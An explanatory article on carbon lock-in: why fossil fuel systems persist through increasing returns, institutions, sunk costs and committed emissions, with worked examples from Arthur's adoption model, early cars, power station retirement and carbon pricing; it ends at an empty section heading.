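# Carbon lock-in: why fossil fuel systems persist and what it costs to change them

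## What carbon lock-in means

Carbon lock-in is the tendency of fossil fuel systems to persist because technology, institutions and behaviour reinforce one another. By the 1990s engineers had identified many kinds of equipment that burned less fuel and, by their calculations, saved buyers money, such as variable-speed motors, better lighting and power stations that sold their waste heat. Firms and households were slow to buy it, and the idea of carbon lock-in began as an attempt to explain why. Gregory Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, asked why these technologies did not spread faster if they existed, paid for themselves and cut emissions.

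Economists who modelled whole economies assumed that an economy already uses its resources efficiently. Under that assumption, there are no free savings left to find, and any cut in carbon dioxide (CO2) must reduce the production of something else. If factories do not buy an efficient motor that engineers consider a bargain, the engineers must have overlooked a cost, perhaps the output lost while the production line is stopped to install it. The inference is valid, but it derives the hidden cost from the assumption of efficiency, without anyone having to find and measure it.

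Unruh countered with cases in which firms and governments had found ways to save both carbon and money. In 1980 the UK Department of Energy identified cost-effective ways to cut the country's energy intensity (the energy it uses per unit of economic output) by 20%. A second study in 1990, after the country had made those savings, found another 20%. These findings count against the view that the economy has no slack, but they also show that the UK could act on such savings within ten years. Unruh called this kind of evidence anecdotal and granted that systematic study had not resolved the question.

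The other explanation at the time looked at barriers facing the individual buyer. For example, a manager with little time follows rules of thumb, a customer cannot check the seller's claims, or a landlord chooses the boiler while the tenant pays for the gas. Unruh accepted that these barriers exist but thought the explanation too narrow, since a buyer who is well informed and pays his own bills can still run into laws and networks that suit a different technology. The head of Trigen Energy, which sold combined heat and power plants, published an account of the institutional obstacles he met in selling them, for policymakers who could not understand why equipment that saved money was not spreading.

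Unruh argued that industrial economies have become locked into fossil fuels because technologies and institutions developed together, each making the other harder to replace. Increasing returns drive this process, meaning that a technology becomes cheaper or more useful as more people adopt it. An early lead therefore tends to grow, and alternatives can stay shut out for long periods even when they are better.

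### The techno-institutional complex

Unruh coined the term "techno-institutional complex" for a large technical system together with the public and private institutions that grew up with it and sustain it. He distinguishes three layers. The first is the physical equipment, which for electricity means power stations, wires and the machines that people plug in. The second is the organisations that build and run the equipment, such as a private utility in the United States or a state power company elsewhere. The third is the wider institutions of society, including law, government, professional training and custom.

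His example is American electricity supply. The government approves a new power station or offers an incentive to build one. As the system grows, the unit cost falls and the supply becomes more reliable. Cheap, reliable electricity attracts new customers, and inventors create new appliances that use it. Demand rises, regulators approve more capacity to meet it, and the cycle repeats.

This cycle doesn't require anyone to be foolish or corrupt. A blackout could end a regulator's career, so regulators have good reason to prefer the kinds of plant they know. A utility regulated by a public service commission becomes good at managing the commission, a skill Unruh considers at least as important to the company as running its power stations. Government support also goes mainly to the system as a whole rather than to favoured companies. The US government sued General Motors under antitrust law while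 it kept the wider system growing by extending the road network and protecting oil supplies.

Lock-in also occurs outside fossil fuel systems. Another of Unruh's examples is American air traffic control. At the end of the 1990s, the Federal Aviation Administration still relied on designs it had installed in the 1950s and 1960s, despite having spent nearly two decades and more than $41 billion trying to modernise them.

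Unruh admits that his diagrams of these cycles are rudimentary and that testing their causal claims would require a formal model, which he did not attempt. The diagrams show where resistance to change might come from, but they don't measure how strong it is. A fuel that was cheaper than its rivals would also keep its market position, even without a techno-institutional complex around it.

### Momentum and path dependence

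Much of this came from the history of technology. In *Networks of Power* (1983), the American historian Thomas Hughes described how electricity spread through Western cities between 1880 and 1930. He used the word "momentum" for the tendency of a large technical system to keep its course as people, money and organisations become invested in it. In the account of momentum that Unruh quotes from Hughes, manufacturers first put money into factories to make the machinery. Colleges then taught the new practice and research institutes worked on its unsolved problems. Meanwhile, more engineers, managers and skilled workers invested their experience in it. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), an essay on the book, adds the investors and banks that had put money into the physical works.

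Hughes proposed momentum as an alternative to the belief that technology follows a fixed course of its own. Thomas Edison opened his first electric system in New York in 1882 using direct current, which could travel less than 2 km. His rivals at Westinghouse backed alternating current, which could travel much further and so allowed large power stations close to the coal. The two sides fought in the courts and the newspapers as well as in the market, most fiercely between 1887 and 1892. Even after alternating current won, cities built very different systems with it. Chicago had a few large power stations and London had many small ones, a difference Hughes traced to factors such as municipal boundaries and the interests of large customers. Much was still undecided before people had committed money and training to one arrangement.

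A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences. Scholars disagree about what else the term requires. *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023), a review across several disciplines, quotes the political scientist Margaret Levi, who says it has to mean that once a country has started down a track, the costs of turning back are very high. The sociologist James Mahoney has a stricter definition, in which the sequence must begin with a contingent event, one that could have gone otherwise, and then continue more or less on its own. Under Levi's definition it is enough to show that leaving coal is expensive now, while Mahoney's also requires showing that a different early event would have led away from coal, which is much harder. "Lock-in" is similarly ambiguous. Goldstein and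 colleagues observe that it is often hard to tell whether a writer means a theory of why fossil fuels persist or only the fact that they do.

Unruh mainly adds the role of the state to Hughes's account. A government can override the market, for instance by making the return on a power station nearly risk-free, and its rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. Unruh cites the economist Oliver Williamson's finding that laws and government structures change over decades, and customs and values over centuries.

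He called lock-in persistent but denied that it is permanent. Whale oil gave way to gas lighting and gas to electricity; canals gave way to railways and railways to lorries. He argued that carbon-based systems can delay their replacement but not prevent it. Lock-in is therefore a claim about timing, and whether a country has given up coal is not enough to confirm or refute it. Testing the claim means estimating how much sooner the change would have come under different institutions, which cannot be observed directly.

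### Three types of lock-in

*Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016), a literature review that Unruh co-wrote, sorts the mechanisms into three types. The first, infrastructural and technological lock-in, covers the equipment that burns fuel, the pipelines and refineries that serve it, and the buildings and street plans that determine how much energy people need. These range from short-lived boilers to power stations that last for decades and some street patterns that have survived for many centuries.

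Institutional lock-in concerns government, law and decision-making, and the review's emphasis here differs from that of Unruh's original paper. Technological lock-in is mostly unplanned, but Seto and colleagues argue that institutional lock-in is intended, because people who benefit from an arrangement write the rules to make it hard to undo. An energy company that profits from a rule can use the money to defend it. An institution may therefore work exactly as its designers wished while harming everyone else, and pointing out the harm will not by itself persuade them to change it.

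The third type is behavioural, and it includes both individual habits and shared practices. A choice that a person once weighed becomes automatic with repetition, and tends to change only when circumstances do. In a study of 14,000 Brussels residents, people who had recently moved were more likely to apply for energy subsidies than people who had spent over three years in the same home. Indoor temperature is an example of a shared practice. People are comfortable over quite a wide range of temperatures, but the needs of electronic equipment have helped make about 22°C the standard for buildings, and heating and cooling systems use energy to maintain it. This type has the least evidence of the three, and according to the review, researchers know very little about how long it lasts.

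The review also claims that the three types reinforce one another so closely that an effort to break one increases resistance in the others. This seems too strong as a general rule, because in one of the review's own examples the effort also strengthened support for change. A German law that guaranteed payments for renewable electricity encouraged investment and enlarged the market, and industry associations then lobbied harder for renewables. Resistance did increase, as the established power companies tried to have the law overturned, but their failure reassured investors, and renewables grew even faster.

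The German case is relevant to the review's point that lock-in is "normatively neutral", meaning that it favours whatever is already in place. Carbon lock-in is bad, on this view, because it blocks a change that people have good reason to want, but the same mechanisms can protect a system worth keeping. France responded to the oil embargoes of the 1970s by building nuclear power stations, which raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from 25% in 1980 to 75% in 2012. Neither protests at home nor the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima appear to have changed that course. Supporters of a low-carbon policy can lock it in with the same methods that defenders of fossil fuels use. Seto and colleagues suggest laws with no expiry date, standards that tighten automatically, and a requirement of unanimity for repeal.

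The review acknowledges that locking in clean technology has risks. Many of the decisions that now keep fossil fuels in place looked beneficial when governments made them, and a clean technology can shut out a cleaner or cheaper one. For example, silicon solar cells dominate the market, and when the review appeared, US federal agencies were spending far more on silicon research than on perovskite, a newer material with the potential for better efficiency at lower cost.

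### Sunk cost, levelised cost and the carbon price

Some of the persistence of fossil fuels needs no institutions to explain it, only ordinary accounting. A sunk cost is money already spent that the owner cannot recover by closing or selling the asset. Most of the cost of building a coal-fired power station is sunk on the day it opens. The levelised cost of electricity is the average cost per unit over a plant's whole life, including the cost of building it:

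levelised cost = present value of all costs ÷ present value of all electricity generated

"Present value" means that money and output in later years count for less than the same amounts today. A carbon price is a charge per tonne of CO2 that a government imposes through a tax or tradable permits.

An example with invented figures shows how the three fit together. Suppose electricity from a new coal station has a levelised cost of $80 per megawatt-hour, including $35 for fuel and other running costs, and electricity from a new solar farm has a levelised cost of $50, ignoring the cost of covering the hours without sun. An investor choosing what to build picks solar because it is cheaper. The owner of an existing coal station has already paid for its construction, so he compares only the $35 running cost with the $50 for new solar, and keeps burning coal. If his station emits one tonne of CO2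 per megawatt-hour, a carbon price of $15 a tonne makes the two options cost the same, and above $15 replacing the station is cheaper.

Seto and colleagues reproduce estimates, based on this comparison, of the carbon price at which early replacement pays. At the costs of the time, that price was as much as $100 a tonne for coal-fired power stations and more than $1,000 a tonne for cars with combustion engines. A car is expensive relative to the fuel it burns, so a charge on the fuel must be very high before scrapping the car early saves money.

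But sunk cost alone delays change only until the equipment wears out. In the example, the owner will build solar when his coal station reaches the end of its life. Lock-in in Unruh's sense also requires that institutions, skills and expectations lead him to build another coal station even then, or to keep the old one running after replacing it would be cheaper.

### The size of the system

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Fossil fuels provided 86% of it, and the energy sector emitted about 35.8 billion tonnes of CO2. Evans and Nam (2026) note on the climate news site Carbon Brief that the fossil share was the lowest on record, although coal, oil and gas each reached a record high that year. The share had fallen to 91% by 1986 as nuclear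 power grew, and has fallen about five percentage points in the nearly forty years since.

The 86% figure counts all the heat in the coal that goes into a power station, but only the electricity that comes out of a solar panel. Roughly two-thirds of all primary energy, the energy in its raw form, is lost before it does anything useful, mostly as waste heat from burning fuel. Evans and Nam conclude that the figure exaggerates both what fossil fuels contribute and how much clean energy it would take to replace them. Counting methods also vary, so comparing today's 86% with the roughly 80% in the 2016 review by Seto and colleagues would wrongly suggest that the fossil share had risen.

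Over the past decade, supply from wind and solar grew fivefold, but coal also grew by 6%, oil by 9% and gas by 21%. The new sources have therefore mostly added to fossil fuels rather than replaced them. Electricity was an exception in 2025 because low-carbon sources met all of the growth in demand and generation from fossil fuels stayed flat.

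## How growing adoption entrenches a technology

Unruh took the idea of increasing returns from W. Brian Arthur, a Stanford economist who in the 1980s studied markets where each sale makes the next one more likely. Most textbook markets have diminishing returns instead. A country that keeps building dams, for example, eventually has to use worse rivers, so hydropower becomes more expensive as it spreads, which leaves room for other ways of generating electricity.

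### Four sources of increasing returns

In *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation*, Foxon (2002) briefly defines the four sources that Arthur identified. Scale economies come from spreading a fixed cost over more output. A power company pays for its station and wires whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so each new customer lowers the average cost.

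Learning effects arise as makers and users find and fix problems through practice. One measure of them is the learning rate, the fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. The early petrol engine improved quickly as people built and raced it. In *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, the economic historian Foreman-Peck collected results from French road races, in which nearly all the finishers ran on petrol. Their average speed rose from about 12 miles per hour in a 744-mile race in 1895 to more than 26 in a race almost twice as long in 1899.

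Expectations matter because buyers want something that will last. A household that installs a gas boiler is counting on gas, spare parts and people who can mend it still being available in fifteen years, and that looks more likely if the neighbours have gas boilers too.

Network effects arise when a technology becomes more useful to each person as more people adopt it. More petrol cars support more filling stations, which make a petrol car more convenient to own. The same is true of electric cars and chargers. Using data from 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017, *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) found a pattern of sales consistent with this effect and with drivers' fear of running out of charge.

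### Arthur's adoption model

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a small model of such a market. Its best-known version is in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Each buyer keeps the old machine until it wears out and must then choose a new one at once. The buyer knows how good both technologies are that day, picks the more suitable one, and doesn't try to guess what later buyers will do.

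In a simple model of two technologies, A and B, country drivers prefer A by 3 units of value and city drivers prefer B by 3. Each adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. Equal numbers of country and city drivers buy in random order. At first they all buy their favourite, so each country driver adds one to A's lead and each city driver subtracts one. The lead therefore behaves like the running score in a series of coin tosses.

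A city driver compares the two like this:

value of A − value of B = 0.1 × (A's lead) − 3

When A leads by 30, he finds them equally good. When it leads by 31, he buys A. Country drivers were buying A already, so every sale now goes to A and the lead can only grow. By the time it reaches 100, A is worth 7 units more than B even to a city driver. B takes the whole market in the same way if it gets 31 ahead first. The general rule, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives from a table of payoffs, is:

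lead at which buyers switch = strength of their preference ÷ value added by each earlier adopter

A long enough series of coin tosses is certain to produce a lead of 31 for one side. In this example, reaching that lead takes 961 purchases on average (31 × 31), if drivers who find the two technologies equal stay with their favourite. An observer who knew every driver's preferences, but not the order of their arrival, could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one. Early luck strongly affects the outcome. If A happens to get 10 purchases ahead, its chance of winning rises from a half to about two-thirds. Preferences still affect the odds. If country drivers kept choosing A until B led by more than 60, and city drivers behaved as before, A would win about two times in three from an even start.

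The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all drivers are alike, A is worth 10 to them and gains 0.1 with each sale, and B is worth 8 and gains 0.3. The first driver buys A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and B never sells. After 100 sales, A is worth 20. B would have been worth 38 after the same number of sales, but it is still worth 8 because nobody has bought it.

Arthur concluded that small subsidies do nothing once a technology has locked in. In the example, a government could get B going at the start by making up the difference in value for the first seven buyers, at a total cost of about 8 units. After 100 sales of A, it would have to subsidise forty buyers, at a total cost of about 246. It would also have to know that B was the better choice, and the evidence for that would appear only after people had used it. Arthur thought governments with a clear favourite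 did best to tilt the market towards it at the outset, but he warned that exploring many unproven technologies is expensive.

The model leaves out much, including firms that cut prices to win early customers and buyers who wait to see what others do. Arthur thought expectations about later buyers would usually strengthen lock-in. But he left open whether real markets behave like the model, and the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed his best-known examples.

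### From a dominant design to an industry

In Arthur's model, each sale changes only the product's value. Unruh also considered how firms change, starting with what innovation researchers call a dominant design. When a product is new, several versions compete and nobody knows which will last. Once one wins enough of the market to become the standard, makers of the others switch to it or go out of business. The surviving firms then put less effort into developing new kinds of product and more into making the standard one cheaply.

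Firms also organise themselves around the technology they make. General Motors divided engine development among 22 teams, covering areas such as ignition and lubrication. This suits a company that wants a better petrol engine, but the skills these teams build up are of little use for a car without one. Unruh cites research showing that established firms prefer to invest in what they already do well, and that when a new technology threatens them they often respond by improving the old one.

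Suppliers adapt as well. Cars needed oil, glass and rubber, and each of these industries developed skills and plant whose value depended on the number of cars. The petrol engine also relied on inventions such as the gearbox. It runs well only within a narrow range of speeds, so it was of little use in a car without one. Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?* credits the French engineer Emile Levassor with the first workable gearbox, in 1891.

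Technical standards tie these industries together. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects with. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* points out that an electrical appliance will not sell if it doesn't fit the socket. Standards for voltage and for the octane rating of petrol likewise make energy supplies compatible with the equipment that uses them. These standards reduce the risk of investing, since a refinery and an engine maker can each rely on the other to follow them. But a firm whose design needs a different standard must persuade the others to change too, and each may sensibly wait for another to go first. Changing a standard by policy has proved hard even when the benefits are plain. Unruh's example is the American failure to adopt metric units despite repeated official attempts.

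Finance also tends to favour the established technology. According to figures Unruh quotes, American companies funded nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own cash flow, including retained earnings (profits they kept instead of paying out). The firms with most to invest are therefore those that already sell the dominant design. Banks prefer borrowers with collateral and a record of repaying debt, and these tend to be the same firms. A company with an unfamiliar technology has to turn to venture capital or government research programmes, which cost more or impose stricter conditions. This part of the argument is plausible but thinly supported. The 90% figure covers American business as a whole and doesn't show what firms spent the money on. An oil company, for example, can use retained earnings to build wind farms if it expects them to be profitable.

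Growing adoption also entrenches a technology outside the firms that make it, through training and professional bodies. In the United States, the YMCA and the automobile clubs set up schools for mechanics, and universities created departments of highway and automobile engineering. The Society of Automotive Engineers dates from 1905 and the United Auto Workers union from 1936. Students had good reason to train for existing jobs, and the departments taught them the accepted methods as rules of thumb. Unruh, following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, argued that unions and professional bodies come to share the manufacturers' interest in growth because their members' work depends on it.

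### Steam, electric and petrol cars

Unruh's main example of a dominant design is the petrol car. He writes that in 1885 people considered the petrol engine the least promising way to drive a carriage because it was noisy, dirty, complicated and dangerous. But its fuel was very cheap, since petrol was then a by-product of making kerosene for lamps. Drawing on Arthur, Unruh also points to chance events. The authorities closed the horse troughs from which steam cars took their water, and the result of a race in 1895 led the manufacturer Ransom Olds to switch to petrol. In this account, mass production then lowered the price of petrol cars and shut out the alternatives.

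Mass production cannot explain why steam cars lost to petrol. In 1904 all but 300 of the 21,692 cars made in America ran on petrol, and Ford did not begin making the Model T in large batches until 1908. The best-selling car of the earlier period was a steamer, the Locomobile, and it still lost out despite its sales. In 1900 American firms made 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and only 936 petrol cars, according to the census figures that Foreman-Peck uses. These figures fit poorly with Arthur's view that petrol had gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898. Unruh's count of 1,900 American makers of petrol cars in the 1890s looks too high, because Foreman-Peck's data show only 630 American firms of all three kinds entering the industry between 1895 and 1904.

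Foreman-Peck explains the result by running costs. A steam car needed no gearbox and was cheap to build, at an average of $682 against $938 for a petrol car. But it also burned petrol, to heat its boiler, and used it less efficiently. In an American trial in 1902, steamers averaged 8.4 miles per gallon and petrol cars 16.1. Steam did best in the United States because petrol there cost perhaps half as much as in Europe. As cars became more reliable and people drove them further, fuel costs came to matter more than the purchase price. The horse troughs probably mattered little, since makers could fit a condenser to recycle the water. In the 1902 trial, White's steamers, which had condensers, used less than 10 gallons of water per 100 miles, while most other steamers used between 80 and 115.

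Foreman-Peck also points out that petrol won in all four of the main car-making countries. If steam had had an even chance in each, and the four markets had been independent, it would have lost in all of them only about 6% of the time. But the markets were not independent, which weakens this argument. Foreman-Peck himself describes how American engineers read European journals and copied European petrol cars, so France's early commitment to petrol may have influenced what happened elsewhere. His evidence on fuel costs doesn't depend on the markets being independent and is the better argument.

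The case for lock-in is stronger for electric cars. The economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen studied more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942, as they describe in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* (2021). Electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not after adjusting for performance, and by the 1910s they could travel about 90 miles on a charge. The lack of electricity outside the cities held them back. Manufacturers chose petrol under the conditions of the early 1900s and did not switch back when the grid reached more people. In the study's simulations, a grid that had spread 15 or 20 years earlier would have been enough to shift the balance towards electric cars. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports that with a 20-year head start for the grid, electric cars might have taken 68–79% of the market.

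Foreman-Peck judges the electric car less favourably. In the late 1890s its batteries needed recharging every 16 miles and replacing at least every other year, and he attributes its later American sales to a niche that disappeared when roads improved and petrol cars gained electric starters. The two accounts cover partly different periods, and the market shares come from a simulation of a counterfactual history. But both explain the outcome by large, identifiable conditions such as fuel prices, roads and power lines, rather than by small accidents like those in Arthur's model. The petrol car is therefore a poor example of a technology that won by luck, although the order of events may have mattered a great deal, since the grid came after the industry had chosen petrol.

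### The electricity loop

Unruh describes a cycle in American electricity supply that combines increasing returns with regulation. In an invented example, a power company has fixed costs of $60 million a year and sells a million megawatt-hours, so it must charge $60 per megawatt-hour to cover them. The regulator approves a second, more economical station. Because approval makes the investment nearly risk-free, with a return that Unruh puts at 5–10% before inflation, the company builds it. Fixed costs rise to $100 million and capacity doubles. If the company sells all the new output, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls to $50. Electricity is now cheaper, so people use more of it until demand approaches the capacity of the two stations, and the regulator approves a third.

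This cycle doesn't depend on the stations burning coal or gas. Nuclear stations kept a similar cycle going in France. The cycle explains why the grid grew, and why it grew around large central stations, better than it explains the choice of fuel.

Foxon gives British examples of rules that favoured established generators. New trading arrangements in 2001 lowered wholesale prices but also cut the output of small generators, especially renewables and plants that sold their waste heat. Small generators that connected to local networks paid higher connection charges than large stations on the national system. Meanwhile the cycle of rising demand and new capacity continued, by then mainly with gas. Britain had run schemes to support renewable electricity since 1990, but Foxon judged in 2002 that they had been too weak to overcome these advantages.

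### Where the mechanism weakens

The loop depends on growing demand. If customers in the example buy only a quarter of the second station's output, the company has to recover $100 million from 1.25 million megawatt-hours, and the fixed cost rises to $80 per megawatt-hour. Higher prices then discourage use, and the regulator has no reason to approve a third station. The company must sell more than two-thirds of the new output to bring the cost below the original $60.

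Increasing returns also have limits. Unruh draws them as an S-shaped curve, with rapid gains while a technology is spreading and small ones as its market fills up. The efficiency of steam turbines in power stations, for example, had levelled off near 36% decades before he wrote. In Arthur's model, such a limit can prevent lock-in. If earlier adopters could add at most 2 units to the value of either technology, no lead would overcome a driver's preference of 3 units, and both technologies would keep a share of the market.

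Arthur expected most ways of generating power to share the market in this way, because they depend heavily on inputs that become scarcer with use. The Wilson Quarterly's *Diminished to Death* reports his view that diminishing returns still largely describe the "bulk-processing, smokestack economy". His model therefore fits connected systems, such as grids, cars and filling stations, better than coal mines or oilfields, where producers tend to use up the cheapest deposits first.

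The greatest threat to an established technology is a rival that also has increasing returns, since each sale of the rival narrows the gap between them. Foxon concluded that governments should try to start the same four processes in cleaner technologies. Norwegian evidence on electric cars suggests governments should spend early. The first chargers in a municipality had a lasting and growing effect on sales, but each additional charger made less difference as the network grew, according to the MIT Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research. Spreading new chargers over more sites also increased sales more than adding them to existing sites, which the centre links to drivers' fear of running out of charge.

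## Plants and reserves already paid for

Even if a clean technology becomes cheap enough to win every order for new power stations, it may still have to compete with old stations, whose owners need to cover only their running costs. How long the old stations keep operating depends partly on the price of electricity.

Suppose a coal station costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run, a new clean plant needs $60 to cover its full cost, and electricity sells for $40. The coal station's owner still makes $10 on each megawatt-hour, so the station stays open even if recovering its construction cost would take a price of $70. While the price stays between $30 and $60, nobody has a financial reason to close the old station or build the new one.

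If the coal station emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, the two options cost the same when:

carbon price = ($60 − $30) ÷ 0.9 tonnes ≈ $33 per tonne

A much lower charge would close the first few stations. At a market price of $40, a charge of just over $11 a tonne eliminates the owner's margin. But each closure makes electricity scarcer and raises its price, which helps the stations that remain. The price can rise to $60 before clean plants enter the market, so the last coal stations stay open until the charge reaches $33.

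Cheaper clean power also narrows the gap. If the new plant's full cost falls to $45, a charge of $17 is enough, and below $30 the owner would save money by replacing his station even without a charge. A large repair bill has a similar effect, because the owner has not yet spent that money and can avoid spending it by closing the station.

### Waiting for the carbon price to fall

Closing a power station is usually permanent, while the carbon price rises and falls. In the European Union's emissions trading system, it ranged from €3 to €100 a tonne between 2010 and 2025. An owner who is losing money may therefore keep a plant open in the hope that the price will drop.

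Rhoden (2026), in *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants*, modelled this decision for 850 stations in 32 countries. Every five years from 2025 to 2045, each owner looks at the carbon price and either keeps the station running or closes it for good. The price moves at random between a low, a middle and a high level. Spreading these levels further apart leaves the average unchanged, so any effect on owners comes from uncertainty alone. With a steady carbon price, a typical hard coal station closes at about €42 a tonne. If the price can swing 50% either side of its average, the owner waits until the average reaches €47. The increase in the closing price is about 11% for gas and for lignite (brown coal), and it roughly halves if the swings are half as wide.

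In the model, gas stations also close before lignite stations, at a carbon price of about €45 a tonne compared with €68, although lignite emits nearly three times as much CO2 per megawatt-hour. This is because lignite is much cheaper fuel. Rhoden assumes that electricity sells for €80 per megawatt-hour. A gas station spends €55 of that on fuel and about €11 on fixed upkeep, which leaves €14. Since it emits 0.36 tonnes of CO2, a carbon price of about €39 uses up that margin. A lignite station spends only €2 on fuel and €12 on upkeep, which leaves €66. Although it emits more than a tonne, the carbon price must reach about €63 to use up its margin. These sums leave out ageing, closure costs and uncertainty, so they differ a little from the model's results. The inputs are too coarse for the gap of less than €2 between hard coal and gas to mean much, but lignite clearly closes last.

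At a carbon price of €80 a tonne, roughly the average in 2025, every station in the model closes at once. Real stations are still running, partly because they have income that the model omits, such as payments for standing ready and high prices when electricity is scarce. The model also holds the electricity price at €80 however many stations close. Real owners can also close a station temporarily. Rhoden cites an earlier study of a coal station with ten years left, whose owner closes it permanently at about €46 a tonne if the only alternative is to keep running, but waits until €162 if he can also close it temporarily. Sunk cost is therefore only part of the reason old stations stay open. Some of the other reasons, such as payments for standing ready, come from the rules of the electricity market.

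### Counting committed emissions

Committed emissions are the CO2 that existing equipment will emit if it runs for its expected life. National accounts record emissions in the year they occur. Davis and Socolow (2014), in *Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions*, proposed a second set of accounts that enters all of a power station's future emissions in the year it opens. For a coal station of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) that runs at 53% of its capacity for 40 years and emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the entry is:

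1,000 MW × 8,760 hours a year × 53% × 0.9 tonnes × 40 years ≈ 167 million tonnes

A one-gigawatt coal station commits the world to about 167 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over its lifetime, so six commit it to about a billion. Davis and Socolow reach the same figure per station from different inputs, since the coal stations built between 2000 and 2012 ran at only 44% of capacity but emitted 1.09 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A gigawatt of gas capacity commits half as much, and new gas plants for data centres add to the total.

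Annual emissions figures don't show the growth in committed future emissions. The world's fossil fuel power stations emitted about 14 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2012, while the stations that opened that year committed the world to another 19 billion. Outstanding commitments from electricity had not fallen in any year since 1950, and they grew by about 4% a year between 2000 and 2012.

How much carbon dioxide existing fossil fuel power stations will emit depends heavily on how long they run. Davis and Socolow estimated that the stations existing in 2012 would emit another 307 billion tonnes if each ran for 40 years. With a life of 20 years the figure is 98 billion, and with 60 years it is 578 billion. Stations seldom break down beyond repair, and owners close them when they are no longer profitable, so engineering alone can't determine which lifetime is right. Among 5,841 generators that had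 closed, the median age at closure was 37 years for gas, 35 for oil and 32 for coal. These medians probably understate how long generators will last, because the sample excludes old generators that were still running.

Emissions also depend on how much a station runs. Rhoden calculates that the European stations would emit 5.65 billion tonnes by 2049 if they all stayed open, and half that if they ran half as often. A coal station that a country keeps as a reserve for windless weeks may last 60 years and emit little. Committed emissions are therefore projected from current practice, which owners and governments can change. Davis and Socolow themselves say that "committed" does not mean inevitable.

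*Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (Davis et al., 2010) gave the first global estimate that also included vehicles, factories and buildings. It estimated that existing infrastructure would emit 496 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2010 and 2060, with a range of 282 to 701 billion. Those emissions would have warmed the world to about 1.3°C above pre-industrial levels, and the paper concluded that the most dangerous equipment had not yet been built.

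By 2018, the expected future emissions from existing equipment had risen to about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, over half of it from electricity and about 41% from China. Proposed power stations, including some already under construction, would have added about 188 billion tonnes. Writing in 2026, Rhoden still uses the total of more than 650 billion tonnes but attributes all of it to power stations, which overstates their share.

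The Global Carbon Project, an international team that tracks emissions, estimates that the world can emit only 170 billion more tonnes of CO2 if it is to limit warming to 1.5°C, about four years of emissions at the 2025 rate. Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* puts the budgets for an even chance of staying below 1.7°C and 2°C at 525 and 1,055 billion tonnes. If all the fossil emissions from 2019 to 2025, roughly 250 billion tonnes, came from equipment that existed in 2018, about 400 billion tonnes of the earlier commitment would remain, not counting anything built since. Keeping to 1.5°C without removing CO2 from the air would require owners to close a great deal of working equipment early or use it much less. The 2°C budget leaves room for existing equipment to run to the end of its life, but not for the world to keep replacing it with more equipment that burns fossil fuels.

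### Which equipment is hardest to replace

A tonne of committed emissions does the same harm whether it comes from a coal station or a car, but the cost of avoiding it differs. In *Assessing carbon lock-in*, Erickson (2015) ranked types of equipment by combining four measures. The first two were how long the equipment lasts and the carbon price at which replacing it early would pay, calculated much as in the example above. The third was "over-committed" emissions, meaning the lifetime emissions from the extra equipment the world would install between 2015 and 2030 if it carried on as before, compared with a path to 2°C. The fourth was a rough stand-in for the strength of the institutions around each technology.

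Coal-fired power stations ranked as the greatest risk. They last about 45 years on average and accounted for 200 of the 270 billion tonnes of over-committed emissions. The carbon price needed to replace them early was about $30 a tonne on average, well below the upper figure that Seto and colleagues took from this work. Gas-fired stations accounted for 25 billion tonnes, and replacing them early required a carbon price of about $20 a tonne. Petrol and diesel cars accounted for 14 billion tonnes and required a price of more than $1,000 a tonne. That high price is less worrying than it looks because cars wear out much sooner than power stations, so a government can wait and influence which car the owner buys next.

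The $30 figure relies on a forecast. Erickson compared the running cost of coal with the expected cost of wind power about 20 years later, after further learning had made wind cheaper. An owner in 2015 would therefore have needed a higher carbon price. The over-committed total also depends on its baseline, in which emissions kept climbing steeply. According to the Global Carbon Project, total CO2 emissions have grown by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.9% in the decade before.

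The measure of institutional strength has a more serious weakness. Erickson used market share, reasoning that a widespread technology has more jobs, research and political support behind it. Coal's score of 1.9 is its 2030 share of the electricity market on the high-carbon path (44%) divided by its share on the low-carbon path (23%). But a technology can also have a large market share simply because it is cheap, so the score cannot separate lock-in from an ordinary cost advantage. The ranking is therefore a more reliable guide to which equipment is costly to replace than to why people keep buying it.

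### What early closure costs the owner

Seto and colleagues distinguish two losses from closing a plant early. Stranded investment is the construction cost that the owner has not yet earned back, and stranded profit is what the owner would have made after recovering that cost. Suppose a power station cost $2 billion and has earned back $1.2 billion when a new law closes it. The owner loses the remaining $800 million as well as any later profit. If the law had come 15 years later, the owner might already have recovered the full cost and lost only profit.

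The loss from closing a power station early depends partly on its age. Closing an old station strands little or no investment, while the owner of a young one may still owe money to the banks that financed it. Owners have reason to lobby against these losses, and governments have sometimes paid compensation to secure a closure. Closures can also cause losses for companies that burn no fuel themselves. A gas pipeline has few other uses, so its value depends on the continued use of the power stations and boilers it supplies.

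### The carbon bubble

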